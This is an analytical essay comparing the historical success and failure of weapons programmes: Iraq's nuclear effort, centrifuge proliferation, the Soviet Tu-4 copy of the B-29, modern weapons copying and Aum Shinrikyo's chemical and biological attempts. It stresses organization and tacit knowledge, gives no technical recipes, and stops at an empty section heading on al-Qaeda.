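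Hindsight can also bias accounts of management. Historians who know that a project succeeded may describe its manager as respectful and wise, but may call the same behaviour neglect if the project failed. Hymans calls measurement a critical bottleneck for this research. He describes the numerical index of government quality he uses as very crude, and relies more on the judgement of specialists in each country.

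### Iraq before 1991

Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars on nuclear weapons in the 1980s and produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. The project had started well. According to Hymans, Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi reactor made Iraqi scientists eager to carry out Saddam Hussein's order to build a bomb. They also had money and his support.

Under the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar, the project concentrated on electromagnetic separation, which the Iraqis knew could work because the Manhattan Project had used it to enrich uranium. In 1985 Saddam was promised a major advance by a fixed deadline. *Unclear Physics*, by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, describes how a nervous Jafar reported in April 1987 that the project could not meet the deadline, in a passage reproduced on the blog the Page 99 Test (2016). Pilot trials were still not giving reliable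 results, and the project had left its other approaches short of resources to fund this one. The Manhattan Project had avoided this risk by funding several methods at once.

Later that year, or shortly before, Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took control of the nuclear programme. Hymans describes Kamel's political control as suffocating. Distrustful and domineering decisions had been weakening the staff's morale, and the programme came to depend on unreliable and exploitative foreign suppliers. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the government launched a crash effort to make a single bomb from reactor fuel that was under international inspection. Hymans (2014) recounts in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the effort made almost no progress and that outsiders learned of it only after Kamel defected in 1995. During the war that followed the invasion, the regime made its top nuclear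 staff stay inside their facilities as human shields.

This explanation does not fit the order of events well. Kampani points out that Saddam mostly left the scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, yet they made little progress. He blames Jafar, who ran the project in an authoritarian way, kept its groups from sharing information and preferred his own technical choice to a proven one. Hymans replies that the scientists always worked under threat from Saddam and that Hussein Kamel then made matters much worse. Fear could do harm even without direct orders, for example by leading people to promise too much, but it did not stop Jafar from reporting bad news in 1987.

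Braut-Hegghammer's account fits the early years better. It draws on new archival sources and interviews with scientists and decision makers from Iraq and Libya. In her summary for War on the Rocks, *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, she writes that scientists usually ran both programmes without interference from the ruler. They did not always know what they were meant to do, and Iraqi scientists joked that they were working on "unclear physics". Saddam had built a bloated state in which competing agencies blamed each other, so the scientists lost days to meetings and infighting. According to the Arms Control Association's *Books of Note* (2016), she argues that both rulers weakened their states' institutions to protect their own power, which left them no reliable way to check what their nuclear programmes were achieving.

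Hymans thinks Iraq's rulers controlled the scientists too much, while Braut-Hegghammer thinks the rulers could not supervise them properly. If he is right, independence alone should have helped a great deal. If she is right, the scientists already had much of that independence, and the project lacked clear direction and competent review. Her explanation may hold mainly for the years before 1987, and his mainly for the years after.

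A ruler who cannot judge technical work may also trust the wrong expert. President Juan Perón of Argentina gave Ronald Richter, an Austrian physicist with no peer-reviewed publications, a laboratory on an island in the Andes to develop controlled fusion. Perón announced success to the world, but Richter had misread his own experiment, and Perón lost the support of Argentina's scientists over the affair. Hymans uses the story to warn about recruiting foreign experts, but it is an equally good example of what happens when nobody independent checks the work.

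Kampani notes that the same Iraqi state succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons, so bad government can't be the whole explanation for its nuclear failure. He thinks Iraq also had too few skilled people and too little industry for a nuclear programme. A nuclear project may need more people to cooperate for longer, so that poor organization does it more damage. Comparing weapons programmes within one country is a good way to study this, since the ruler and the institutions stay the same.

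Sources also disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. A Wilson Center seminar description, *Unclear Physics*, states that Iraq "almost managed it", while Hymans thinks it was nowhere near. By his own dates, Iraq's project was nine years old when it ended in 1991. China also took nine years, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea took longer. Iraq may therefore have been running a slow project that a war interrupted, not one that could never have worked. The best evidence for Hymans's view is that the project had produced no highly enriched uranium after nine years.

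### Kemp's small teams

Kemp drew a much less reassuring conclusion from the history of the gas centrifuge. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", resources that many or most developing countries could arguably match today. Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, summarizes the result a little differently in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, saying that 13 of the 20 states that had built enrichment facilities did so without outside help.

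The argument about management depends partly on how many people a programme needs. The blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison with the wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed about 12,000 people at its peak. By the 1960s, he writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. With a project this small, a ruler has far fewer people to mismanage and, given Kemp's average of two years for a simple centrifuge, less time in which to mismanage them.

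American officials and contractors foresaw this decades earlier. Union Carbide, one of the contractors, wrote in a now-declassified report that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The National Security Archive, which published the report, adds that building one still required solving complex technical problems.

If so many countries can enrich uranium, there must be another reason so few have nuclear weapons. Kemp thinks it is mainly political. Italy and Sweden both developed centrifuges independently but never built nuclear weapons. He told MIT News that most such countries seem satisfied to have the capability in case they need it later, and probably value their economic and security ties more than a bomb.

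Kemp's evidence is good support for the claim that a centrifuge project can be small, but weaker support for the claim that nearly any state could carry one out. He measures success by a working centrifuge, which comes earlier than the tested or usable weapon that Hymans requires. A history of centrifuge programmes may also miss states that tried briefly, failed and left few records. Italy and Sweden are rich countries with strong industries, so their success is weak evidence about a poor country with a chaotic government. Iran's slow progress also counts against the broader claim, though its centrifuge was a more difficult design than the simple one Kemp has in mind.

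Hymans considers the idea that small teams of expert managers could now replace huge bureaucracies by buying materials and skills abroad. He answers that badly run projects make poor use of foreign help. That is a good answer to worries about black markets, but it doesn't address the small teams in Kemp's history that managed without help. Hymans's own list also contains little evidence on such teams, because only three countries reached their first bomb with enriched uranium, while six used plutonium and the United States used both.

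Kemp and Hymans disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Kemp expects poor research management to stop only a small subset of future attempts, while Hymans expects it to cause serious trouble in most developing countries. To find out who is right, researchers would need a list of every state that began a centrifuge project, including the short-lived ones, and a measure of each state's institutions made before the outcome was known. A quick success by a badly governed state working alone would favour Kemp's view. North Korea comes fairly close, but it had designs and centrifuges from Khan.

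### Did leaders want the bomb, and who stopped them?

Some of the failed projects may never have had a leader who really wanted a bomb. Hymans tries to rule this out by counting only states whose leaders had decided to build one. He also notes that several French prime ministers tried to ignore their predecessor's decision, yet France tested a bomb in under six years. Fuhrmann thinks he dismisses motivation too quickly. The United States was fighting the Second World War when it built its bomb so fast, and Brazil had less need of one as its security improved.

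Motivation is hard to separate from progress because leaders lose interest in projects that go badly. Hymans suspects that Saddam had basically given up on his scientists by the time he invaded Kuwait. A historian who looked only at the project's last year might blame its failure on a lack of commitment, when that lack of commitment came from six or more years of disappointing results.

Outside intervention also ended some of the projects that Hymans counts as failures. The 1991 war and the inspections after it stopped Iraq's project. Israel bombed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007, six years after the project began, which is as long as Britain and France had each needed to succeed. Libya gave up after investigators exposed its supplier. Poor management may have made these projects slow enough for outsiders to catch them, but we can't tell from the dates they were abandoned whether they would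 eventually have succeeded.

Outside controls could also have slowed the projects down before that. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which nearly all states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, came into force in 1970, just when the success rate fell. Hymans replies that inspections and export bans were feeble until the early 1990s. Inspectors and Western intelligence services did not know about Iraq's huge project until the Gulf War ended. But weak inspections don't prove that outside pressure was weak, because governments also put pressure on suppliers separately from the treaty, and had done so for years. The National Security Archive (2015) describes how the United States stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil in 1954.

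Outside controls may do much of their damage by forcing programmes into secrecy. Kampani argues that a clandestine programme escapes the institutions that would normally check its claims, so the leader depends even more on what his scientists choose to tell him. Secrecy also limits whom the scientists can ask for advice. A state that has signed the treaty has to hide its work even if the inspectors are incompetent, so its programme can suffer these effects without ever being caught. If that is what happened in Iraq, poor management was partly a result of outside controls, and Hymans's point about feeble inspections does not separate the two causes.

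The Manhattan Project was also secret, but it was fast. It was a very large organization that included experienced companies, and engineers from DuPont could challenge the physicists' plans. Secrecy probably does more harm when a state has few competent people and keeps them apart. Comparing secret and open projects of similar difficulty in the same country would help to measure the harm, though few states have run suitable pairs.

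### What both accounts support

Hymans and Kemp would agree that technical ability is a poor predictor of which states acquire nuclear weapons. Many states that could enrich uranium never built weapons, and several that tried hard to build them failed even though the basic science was public. Both also accept that some states cannot organize a research programme well enough to use the technology available to them.

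They also agree that restricting technology is not the main reason why so few states have nuclear weapons. Kemp still sees some value in controls, because they limit access to more advanced centrifuges and can add to the problems of a state that is already badly organized.

A badly governed state can still build a bomb. Hymans claims only that such states usually take much longer and fail more often. North Korea succeeded, but by his count it took 29 years.

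## Copying from a complete example: the Tu-4 and later cases

North Korea received sample centrifuges from Khan as well as designs, so its engineers had machines they could take apart. In the 1940s the Soviet Union took on a much larger task, copying the Boeing B-29, an American heavy bomber, without any help from its makers. Soviet engineers worked from aircraft that had landed on Soviet territory. Their copy, the Tupolev Tu-4, is probably the best evidence of what engineers can do with a complete example.

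### From three bombers to a fleet

The American B-29 programme cost about $3 billion, more than the Manhattan Project, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009). The Soviet Union asked for B-29s as wartime aid, but the United States refused. On 29 July 1944 a B-29 with electrical trouble landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Two more landed intact that year and a fourth crashed. The Soviet government was still at peace with Japan and didn't want to provoke it, so it interned the crews, later let them leave secretly through Iran, and kept the aircraft.

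Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R* describes what followed in detail. It relies largely on Leonid Kerber, a radio and navigation specialist who worked beside the designer Andrei Tupolev and later wrote his biography, so it may give Tupolev too much credit. Tupolev was already designing his own long-range bomber and thought copying the B-29 would be foolhardy. On 22 June 1945 Stalin cancelled Tupolev's design and ordered an exact copy of the B-29, with a two-year deadline.

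Tupolev's engineers dismantled one B-29 and kept another on the ground for reference, while test pilots continued to fly the third. The engineers measured, weighed and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen turned the results into 40,000 detailed drawings. Researchers quoted in CBS News' *Piece By Piece* say the design work took one year and the factories produced aircraft the next.

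The first Tu-4 left its factory in Kazan on 28 February 1947 and flew on 19 May. On 3 August three Tu-4s flew over an air show in Moscow. Western observers took them for the missing B-29s until a fourth aircraft appeared, a passenger version of the same design. The Soviets had little to spare and had used parts of the dismantled B-29 to make the passenger aircraft airworthy. They eventually built about 850 Tu-4s.

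Boeing had also needed about two years to get from the Army's 1940 order for prototypes to a first flight, so the Soviets were not much faster with their copy. But they had started from a much weaker position, with only 32 serviceable four-engined bombers, all of an outdated type, and their first Tu-4 came from a production line rather than a prototype workshop.

### What the aircraft could not show

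A complete aircraft provides much information that drawings omit. Engineers can measure how closely the parts fit together, pilots can learn to fly it, and managers can compare a supplier's part with the original and reject it if it does not match. When Soviet suppliers lobbied for their own products or methods, Tupolev could insist that they match the Boeing sample.

Looking at a part doesn't reveal what it is made of, so the Soviets had to analyse the materials and then change their usual production methods to match them. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, American plastics, synthetic fabrics and lubricants were especially difficult to copy.

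Measuring a part also gives its size but not its tolerance, the range of sizes that would have worked equally well. Suppose a pin measures 10.03 millimetres. The designer may have been willing to accept anything between 9.9 and 10.1, or may have needed this size to within a hundredth of a millimetre. If copiers set the tolerance too loosely, they get parts that don't fit, and if they set it too strictly, they throw away good ones. Comparing the same pin on three aircraft helps a little, but three pins are unlikely to cover the whole permitted range.

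A finished aircraft shows only part of the order in which it was made. Stalin instructed Tupolev's bureau to take the bomber apart in the reverse of Boeing's assembly order, which gave the engineers one workable sequence for final assembly. Dismantling it did not show them how Boeing had shaped each part or what tools its factories had used. The Kazan plant needed its own templates and machine tools, and thousands of workers had to learn new skills.

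The reason for a design choice is the hardest thing to recover from a finished example, as the B-29's aluminium skin shows. Its standard thickness was 1/16 of an inch (1.5875 mm), which Soviet mills could not produce because they worked in metric sizes. Replacing every such sheet with a 1.8 mm one would have made that part of the skin 13% heavier, while using thinner metal throughout might have left some panels too weak. Boeing's designers knew how strong each part needed to be, but the Soviet engineers could not tell this from the metal and had to work it out themselves. Tupolev varied the thickness between 0.8 and 1.8 mm, and the finished Tu-4 was only about 1% heavier than the B-29.

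The two magazines give different accounts of how he handled the measurements on paper. Smithsonian reports that he decided early on not to convert the American units because this would have taken too long, while Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that draftsmen converted every drawing to metric. Either way, the engineers had to redesign the skin, so even an "exact" copy required some original design work.

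### Why Stalin wanted an exact copy

Stalin's order to copy everything made sense because Tupolev's designers didn't know the reasons behind Boeing's design. A heavier pump, for example, may need a stronger bracket, which may get in the way of a cable. Boeing's designers could have predicted such effects, but Tupolev's could not always do so. Every permitted change would also have encouraged suppliers to argue for more.

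The order led the team to copy even a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colour of the interior paint. Kerber said that copying such details protected the team from the secret police, who might have accused it of ignoring Stalin's instructions. These details are therefore not good evidence that the engineers failed to understand what they were copying.

Tupolev departed from the B-29 where copying it would have taken too long. The Tu-4 had Soviet cannon instead of American machine guns. Its engine was a Soviet design based on other engines by Wright, the American company that made the B-29's engines. Soviet factories had built Wright engines under licence for years and could get parts for them. When the aviation industry could not produce the bomber's very large tyres, agents bought some abroad on the war surplus market.

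CBS News reports that the Soviets copied some of the B-29's flaws, and the Tu-4's engines caught fire as the American ones had. But since the engine was not a direct copy, the fires may have been due more to problems common to large piston engines of the time than to blind imitation. Runaway propellers and faulty landing gear also caused trouble, and the Tu-4 became truly operational only in 1948 and 1949. With a B-29 to copy, the Soviets did not have to choose a design, but they still had to correct their own mistakes in building it.

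The most impressive part of the copy was the system that let gunners aim and fire remote turrets through an electrical computer. It contained many parts and switches that Soviet industry had never made, and Western observers had thought it beyond Soviet ability. The system is better evidence than the airframe for the value of having a complete example to copy, because the Soviets had already built large aircraft.

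### Nine hundred suppliers

The dismantled bomber would have been of little use without an organization able to reproduce it. The work involved 64 design bureaus and more than 900 factories, research institutes and other organizations. Most of them did not normally answer to an aircraft designer, so Tupolev asked for a senior official in each ministry, often a deputy minister, to be personally responsible for delivering that ministry's parts on time. Anyone who missed a deadline had to explain the delay to Lavrentiy Beria, who supervised the programme for Stalin and had run the secret police.

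Tupolev kept control of quality and the timetable. A coordinator filled out four cards for every part on order, one each for Tupolev, the aviation ministry, the cooperating ministry and the factory. Two floors of the design bureau displayed the main components, with the name of the manager responsible for each and telephone links to the factories. The cards and the display made it possible to spot a late part before it held up the whole aircraft.

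Fear played a role. Tupolev had spent years as a prisoner, and his staff sometimes had only one day off a month. But Iraq's nuclear scientists worked under threat too, with much worse results. Tupolev also had a clear objective, a sample against which anyone could check the work, and officials who could make other ministries cooperate.

The Tu-4 doesn't show how much a complete example helps on its own, because the project had both a B-29 to copy and Stalin's full support. Tupolev's own bomber was behind schedule and lacked essential bombing and navigation equipment. With the Tu-4's 900 organizations behind it, it might have progressed much faster. Its designers would still have had to develop the electronics, though, so copying the B-29 probably saved several years on those systems at least.

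### The first Soviet bomb

Beria also supervised the Soviet atomic bomb project, which is a useful comparison with the Tu-4 because Stalin demanded both in the same years from the same war-damaged economy. The Tu-4 flew 23 months after Stalin's order. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the American attacks on Japan.

The bomb's designers had detailed information from Klaus Fuchs but no bomb to take apart. A more important difference between the two projects was the industry available to each. The Soviet Union already had a huge aviation industry, which had built 33,000 of a single type of attack aircraft during the war, but it had to create an industry for producing plutonium. The two-year gap between the projects therefore doesn't show how much more a complete example is worth than a set of plans.

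A captured American bomb would not have removed this difficulty. It would have settled many questions about the design and supplied enough plutonium for one explosion, but it would have revealed very little about how to run a plutonium plant like Hanford. An aircraft factory can work out what to make next from a B-29, but a bomb is a much less useful sample for a country that cannot yet make the material inside it.

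British scientists had seen the American bomb at first hand, but they too built a different one. The Americans had assembled part of their bomb in flight, which they considered a wartime necessity. Dennis writes that the British feared their own might arm itself and developed a slightly different device. Like Boeing's sheet metal, the American procedure reflected circumstances that the copiers did not share.

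### Why Groves expected a longer wait

In 1945 Leslie Groves thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty years to build an atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush and the chemist James Conant, who had overseen the American research, had estimated in 1944, nearly correctly, that a country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years.

Groves had good reasons for his view. He had seen how much the project required of American companies, and he doubted that Soviet industry could produce equipment of the same precision. He had also helped the United States and Britain gain control of most of the world's high-grade uranium ore. After spending three years removing industrial obstacles, he naturally expected the same obstacles to stop a poorer country.

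His mistake was to treat these limits as fixed. The Soviet Union mined poorer ore at home and found more in the parts of central Europe that its army had occupied. The government could also give one project the best people and equipment and let the rest of the economy go short, so the whole of Soviet industry did not have to reach American standards, as the Tu-4 shows. In 1945 the commander of the Soviet navy, whose pilots had tested the B-29, sent Moscow a report on technology that Soviet industry could not then produce, but Soviet factories were producing it two years later.

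Fuchs's information and the knowledge that a bomb was possible helped too, but they can't account for most of Groves's error. Bush and Conant made their forecast without knowing about Fuchs. They thought it harder to keep a lead in a field whose basic science was public. One correct forecast is weak evidence that their reasoning was generally better, and Groves's reasoning would have worked well for Libya. Still, his error shows that it is risky to judge what a determined state can do by the average quality of its factories.

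### Intel's copies of its own factories

The American chipmaker Intel has faced a version of Tupolev's problem when moving a manufacturing process from the factory where it was developed to its other factories. Under a rule called Copy Exactly, the new factories reproduce the original's equipment, settings and procedures, including details that nobody has shown to matter.

Intel's engineers have all the drawings and can telephone the people who wrote them, but its factories still copy the process exactly because the documents don't contain everything important. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and a small change to one may ruin the product much later, when the cause is hard to find. Copying everything is safer than trying to decide which details are harmless, and Stalin's order followed much the same logic.

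Intel's copies are also easier to make than the Tu-4 was. The company can buy the same machines from the same suppliers and send the new factory's staff to train at the old one. Intel's rule of copying everything may be more cautious than necessary, since a company that always follows it never learns what it could have left out. Even so, the rule shows that an example to copy can be valuable to people who already have the design information and much of the tacit knowledge. Intel's example is a working factory, which gives far more information about manufacture than its chips do.

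### Has copying become harder?

Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that the Soviet success with the B-29 belongs to a period when weapons were simpler. They dispute the assumption of many international relations scholars that a country which is behind can catch up cheaply by copying because it avoids the leader's research costs and mistakes. In their view, this works only if the imitator can easily acquire the ability to use foreign designs and the leader's know-how spreads easily, and the growing complexity of weapons has undermined both conditions.

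"Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet" compares Germany's imitation of the British battleship *Dreadnought* before the First World War with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany closed the gap quickly despite significant obstacles. China struggled, even though it had the advantages of a globalized economy and used cyber espionage more extensively than any other country. If copying had become easier, China should have been one of the first countries to benefit.

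Japan offers a similar contrast within one country. In 1905 its navy consisted mostly of British-built warships. It bought, studied and thoroughly tested foreign examples, and by 1913 it had commissioned two battleships that were faster and larger than their British counterparts. In the 1980s and 1990s Japan led the world in many high technologies and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. Yet its F-2 fighter was no better than the version of the American F-16 it was based on, and cost at least twice as much to produce. The F-2 was still a working aircraft, and small production runs make any aircraft expensive, so the case is stronger evidence that copying no longer saves money than that copying no longer produces working weapons.

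The paper attributes the difficulty of copying modern weapons partly to their number of parts. It puts a combat aircraft at hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The B-29 doesn't fit this trend well. The Soviets counted about 105,000 parts in it in 1945, perhaps because it was a large bomber or because they included smaller items. A modern fighter would then have only about three times as many parts as an aircraft the Soviets copied in two years, which doesn't seem enough to make copying impractical.

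Their evidence about precision and software is more convincing. A stealth aircraft can lose its low visibility to radar if three screws stick out by less than an eighth of an inch. Someone examining a captured aircraft could measure the screws but might not realize how much they mattered. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, while the F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million. A copier who obtained the finished code could duplicate it perfectly, but would find it much harder to adapt that code to different radars or engines without knowing why the programmers had written it that way.

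Manufacturing tools have also become more specialized. A spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the United States made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet engineers could not use it at first because making the propellers required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the country could build. Before the First World War, by contrast, several industries used the same machine tools, so a country with good civilian factories could use them to make weapons.

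Critics have questioned what should count as failure. Robert Farley pointed out that China, though behind the United States in stealth, was ahead of every other country. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli reply that Russia and China both examined an American F-117 stealth aircraft lost over Serbia, and that the American lead remained. But a crashed aircraft is a poor example to copy from, and the F-117 was already an old design. The continued lead also doesn't show that the wreckage was useless, because the Americans kept improving their own aircraft.

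The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) raises a different objection, that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. A cooperative seller can train the buyer and explain the reasons behind a design, so willing transfers may spread military capability better than espionage does. This is compatible with Gilli and Gilli's theory, which stresses access to experienced people, but makes their conclusion less reassuring for a country that wants to keep its lead. Their evidence on China also ends in 2018, so it can't show how long the gap would last.

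### A machine that makes chips

China's reported attempt to copy an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine may become a harder test than copying a fighter. These machines use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on computer chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls prevent it from selling them to China.

Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype lithography machine. It produced the light it needed but had not yet made working chips. The precision optics, which ASML gets from specialist suppliers in the West, were still a major difficulty.

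The team reportedly had former ASML employees and parts from older ASML machines, so it had more help than Tupolev, who had no one from Boeing. If the project succeeds, it will be hard to tell how much was due to the parts and how much to the engineers. So far, the team is in a similar position to the Soviet propeller makers, who knew what to produce before they had the equipment to produce it. ASML's suppliers spent many years learning to make these optics, and a copier also has to reproduce their skills or find substitutes.

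### When an exemplar is enough

A complete example helps most when the copier can already make something similar. Gilli and Gilli write in The Washington Post that stolen data is most useful to a country that has almost reached the same level by itself. The Soviet aircraft industry was in roughly this position in 1945. It had built large bombers in the 1930s and knew how to make Wright engines, so it could concentrate on the systems that were new to it. Libya had preassembled centrifuges from 1997 but no comparable industry, and after six years it still had no working plant.

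The copier also has to be able to learn from the specimen what makes the product work. Much of the B-29's performance depended on things that engineers could measure or test in a laboratory. When a product's performance depends on how its materials were processed or on a very exact manufacturing process, the copier may need the factory as well as the product. This is why very few companies can make an advanced chip, even though anyone can buy one and examine it.

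Even under good conditions, the copier needs time to test its work and someone with the authority to decide which parts to copy, which to replace and which to buy. All the successful cases here involved powerful states or large companies, so they are weak evidence of whether a small group could do the same.

The copy must also still be useful when it is finished. The Tu-4 could have reached Chicago or New York only on a one-way mission, and American losses of B-29s in the Korean War showed that jet fighters had made the design obsolete. But Stalin had wanted a bomber for the new atomic weapon, and a copy of a seven-year-old American aircraft was good enough for that purpose in October 1951, when a Tu-4 dropped an atomic bomb over the test site in Kazakhstan.

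## Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda: failures of production

Groups without state backing have occasionally tried to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement, ran a chemical programme and the largest biological programme of this kind that investigators have found. Its biological weapons apparently never hurt anyone, but on 20 March 1995 its members released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500.

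Much of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programmes comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), the second edition of a 2011 report. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, and his team interviewed former leaders of the group, including some on death row. According to Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody seems to have questioned them in detail about the biological work before, because the Japanese authorities were more interested in the weapons that had killed people. The interviews took place more than a decade after the events, and the prisoners had reasons to describe their own part favourably.

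### Money, members and legal protection

Aum grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It spent millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections but won hardly any votes. Asahara had been predicting an apocalypse for years, and after this defeat he decided to bring one about. The group was willing to spend millions more on weapons.

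Aum became a registered religious corporation in August 1989, which gave it tax breaks and some legal protection, according to Danzig and colleagues. It ran companies that looked like ordinary businesses and used a dummy company in one land deal. Aum didn't need a procurement network as elaborate as Khan's, because the equipment and materials for its chemical work were sold openly.

Some of Aum Shinrikyo's leading members had scientific training. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had pursued doctoral studies in virology. Masami Tsuchiya, the main chemist, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Another senior member was a doctor.

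Aum bought AK-47 rifles from the former Soviet Union to copy, along with equipment to make its own version in Japan. A Japanese attorney's summary of the court cases, published by ICSA (2009), an association that studies cults, lists a charge of attempting to make about 1,000 rifles between June 1994 and March 1995. The charge mentions only one completed rifle. Factories in many countries have mass-produced this weapon, so neither the design nor the science can explain the shortfall. Aum might have made more with time, since police raids after the subway attack ended the work after nine months. Still, it had trouble achieving regular output even with rifles to copy, machines and money.

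### The contrast between biology and chemistry

In 1990 Aum released what it believed to be a biological toxin at several places around Tokyo and near two American naval bases. No one appears to have fallen ill, and the authorities didn't notice. The group returned to biological weapons in 1992 and carried out more attacks in 1993, with the same result.

Aum's chemists did better, although the group's first attempt to kill with sarin, in March 1994, failed when the equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, 1999). In June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing seven people and injuring about 600. The targets were three judges expected to rule against the group in a land dispute, all of whom survived.

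Even Aum's chemical programme fell far short of its plans. The group built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but Danzig and colleagues found that it never reached factory production. According to Leitenberg (2019), in *A Review of the Question of WMD Terrorism*, Asahara wanted to start a war between the United States and Japan and topple the Japanese government, but the subway attack used sarin that the group had produced in a hurry. A former member told a court in 1997 that the group aimed to control the world. The journalist Shoko Egawa, who followed Aum from its early days, doubts that there was any such plan and attributes the crimes to Asahara's impulses (*Aum Shinrikyo plagued by guru's whims, journalist says*, The Japan Times, 2003).

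Aum's biological and chemical programmes had the same leader and similar funding and secrecy. Danzig attributes their different results to practical skill. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. Endo's training was in viruses, and he had little experience with bacteria.

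Aum's chemical and biological programmes each depended heavily on one man. Tsuchiya, the chemist, was working in his own field, while Endo, who led the biological work, was not. If Aum had recruited an experienced bacteriologist and a chemist from the wrong speciality, the biological programme might have been the more successful one. The case is therefore good evidence that relevant experience matters, but weaker evidence that biology is always the harder subject.

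### How Aum managed its experts

Besides lacking experience, Aum gave its weapons work to trusted believers and valued rank over skill. About a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out most of the serious crimes, and top leaders even drove the trucks. Ordinary members helped in the production buildings, probably often without knowing what they were for. According to a Lawfare summary of the report's findings, this arrangement made the programme easier to keep secret but severely limited the skills available to it. Aum had no equivalent of the companies that Groves could bring into the Manhattan Project.

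Asahara's demands made matters worse. According to Danzig and colleagues, rushed orders and inflated production targets caused accidents. His interests also kept shifting, and each new idea took time from people who already had too little. Members looked into plasma guns and giant mirrors in space, searched the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia for a machine to cause earthquakes, and bought land in Australia where they hoped to find uranium for a nuclear weapon.

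Few people could safely tell Asahara that something wasn't working. The leaders persuaded, isolated or killed members who objected to violence, and in 1989 the group murdered a man who had tried to leave. Secrecy also made it hard to get an outside opinion. According to CNAS, leaders exaggerated the progress of their pet projects to please Asahara. Hymans found similar flattery in badly run state programmes, but a scientist in Iraq had colleagues in other agencies who might criticize his work.

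Aum had clear evidence that its first biological product was harmless. Mice exposed to it showed no ill effects, and a member who fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned never showed any sign of poisoning. The group went ahead with its attacks anyway. At Livermore, nobody could have mistaken the first failed test for a success. Aum could try again many times over five years, but these retries were much less useful because it ignored its test results.

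Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time on it, an explanation that blamed neither him nor his staff for the failures.

### Fear of the police

In autumn 1990 the police arrested three of Aum's leaders over the fraudulent purchase of land for a new compound. The police didn't know that the group was building chemical weapons facilities there. Aum's leaders expected a raid and dismantled both their chemical and biological facilities. They did not resume the biological work until 1992.

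Danzig and colleagues describe police pursuit of Aum as remarkably lax, but found that even occasional police action, or the expectation of it, was very disruptive. In 1993 neighbours complained of a foul smell from one of Aum's buildings in Tokyo. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. By the end of 1994 the police suspected that Aum had sarin, and an attorney writing for ICSA asks why they didn't act before March.

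### How much the organization explains

Asahara's leadership does not fully explain the biological failure, because he also led the sarin programme, which killed people. Bleek argues that even if Aum had solved the problem most likely to have caused the failure, others would probably still have prevented a successful attack. On this account, no single missing input was the bottleneck. Better management might not have been enough without practical skill, and a skilled newcomer would still have had to work for a leader who punished bad news.

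Rosenau's *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) suggests that cults may be the organizations least suited to biological weapons work, because a paranoid and sometimes violent atmosphere is bad for scientific judgement. A group more like a normal laboratory might do better with less money. But the devotion that made Aum's members poor critics also kept them working through repeated failures. The report by Danzig's team, as quoted in Fox News' *Study*, concludes that Aum "found paths to WMD" through trial and error and that other terrorists probably will too. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* (2018) also treats the case as proof that a non-state group can acquire such weapons.

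Aum can reasonably be judged a success or a failure, depending on the standard. It killed 20 people with a nerve agent, which is a success by the standards of most terrorist attacks, but it achieved almost nothing of Asahara's plan for a war between two countries.

### Production or knowledge?

People sometimes say that terrorist groups like Aum fail at production, not knowledge. This is right if "knowledge" means design information or published science. Aum's members could read the literature, and its chemists had already made sarin on a smaller scale, but its sarin plant still failed.

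The summary is misleading if it implies that Aum knew everything it needed to. The hands-on feel that Danzig describes is tacit knowledge, so production failed partly because Aum lacked knowledge. The chemical plant may have had a similar problem, since running a plant takes different skills from running a laboratory, as DuPont's engineers told the physicists in Chicago. Aum had chemists but no firm experienced in building chemical plants.

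Money can buy equipment much faster than it can buy experience. Over five years, Aum spent millions of dollars and acquired buildings, vehicles and a helicopter, but it did not build a team that could make its biological programme work.

### Al-Qaeda: what is documented

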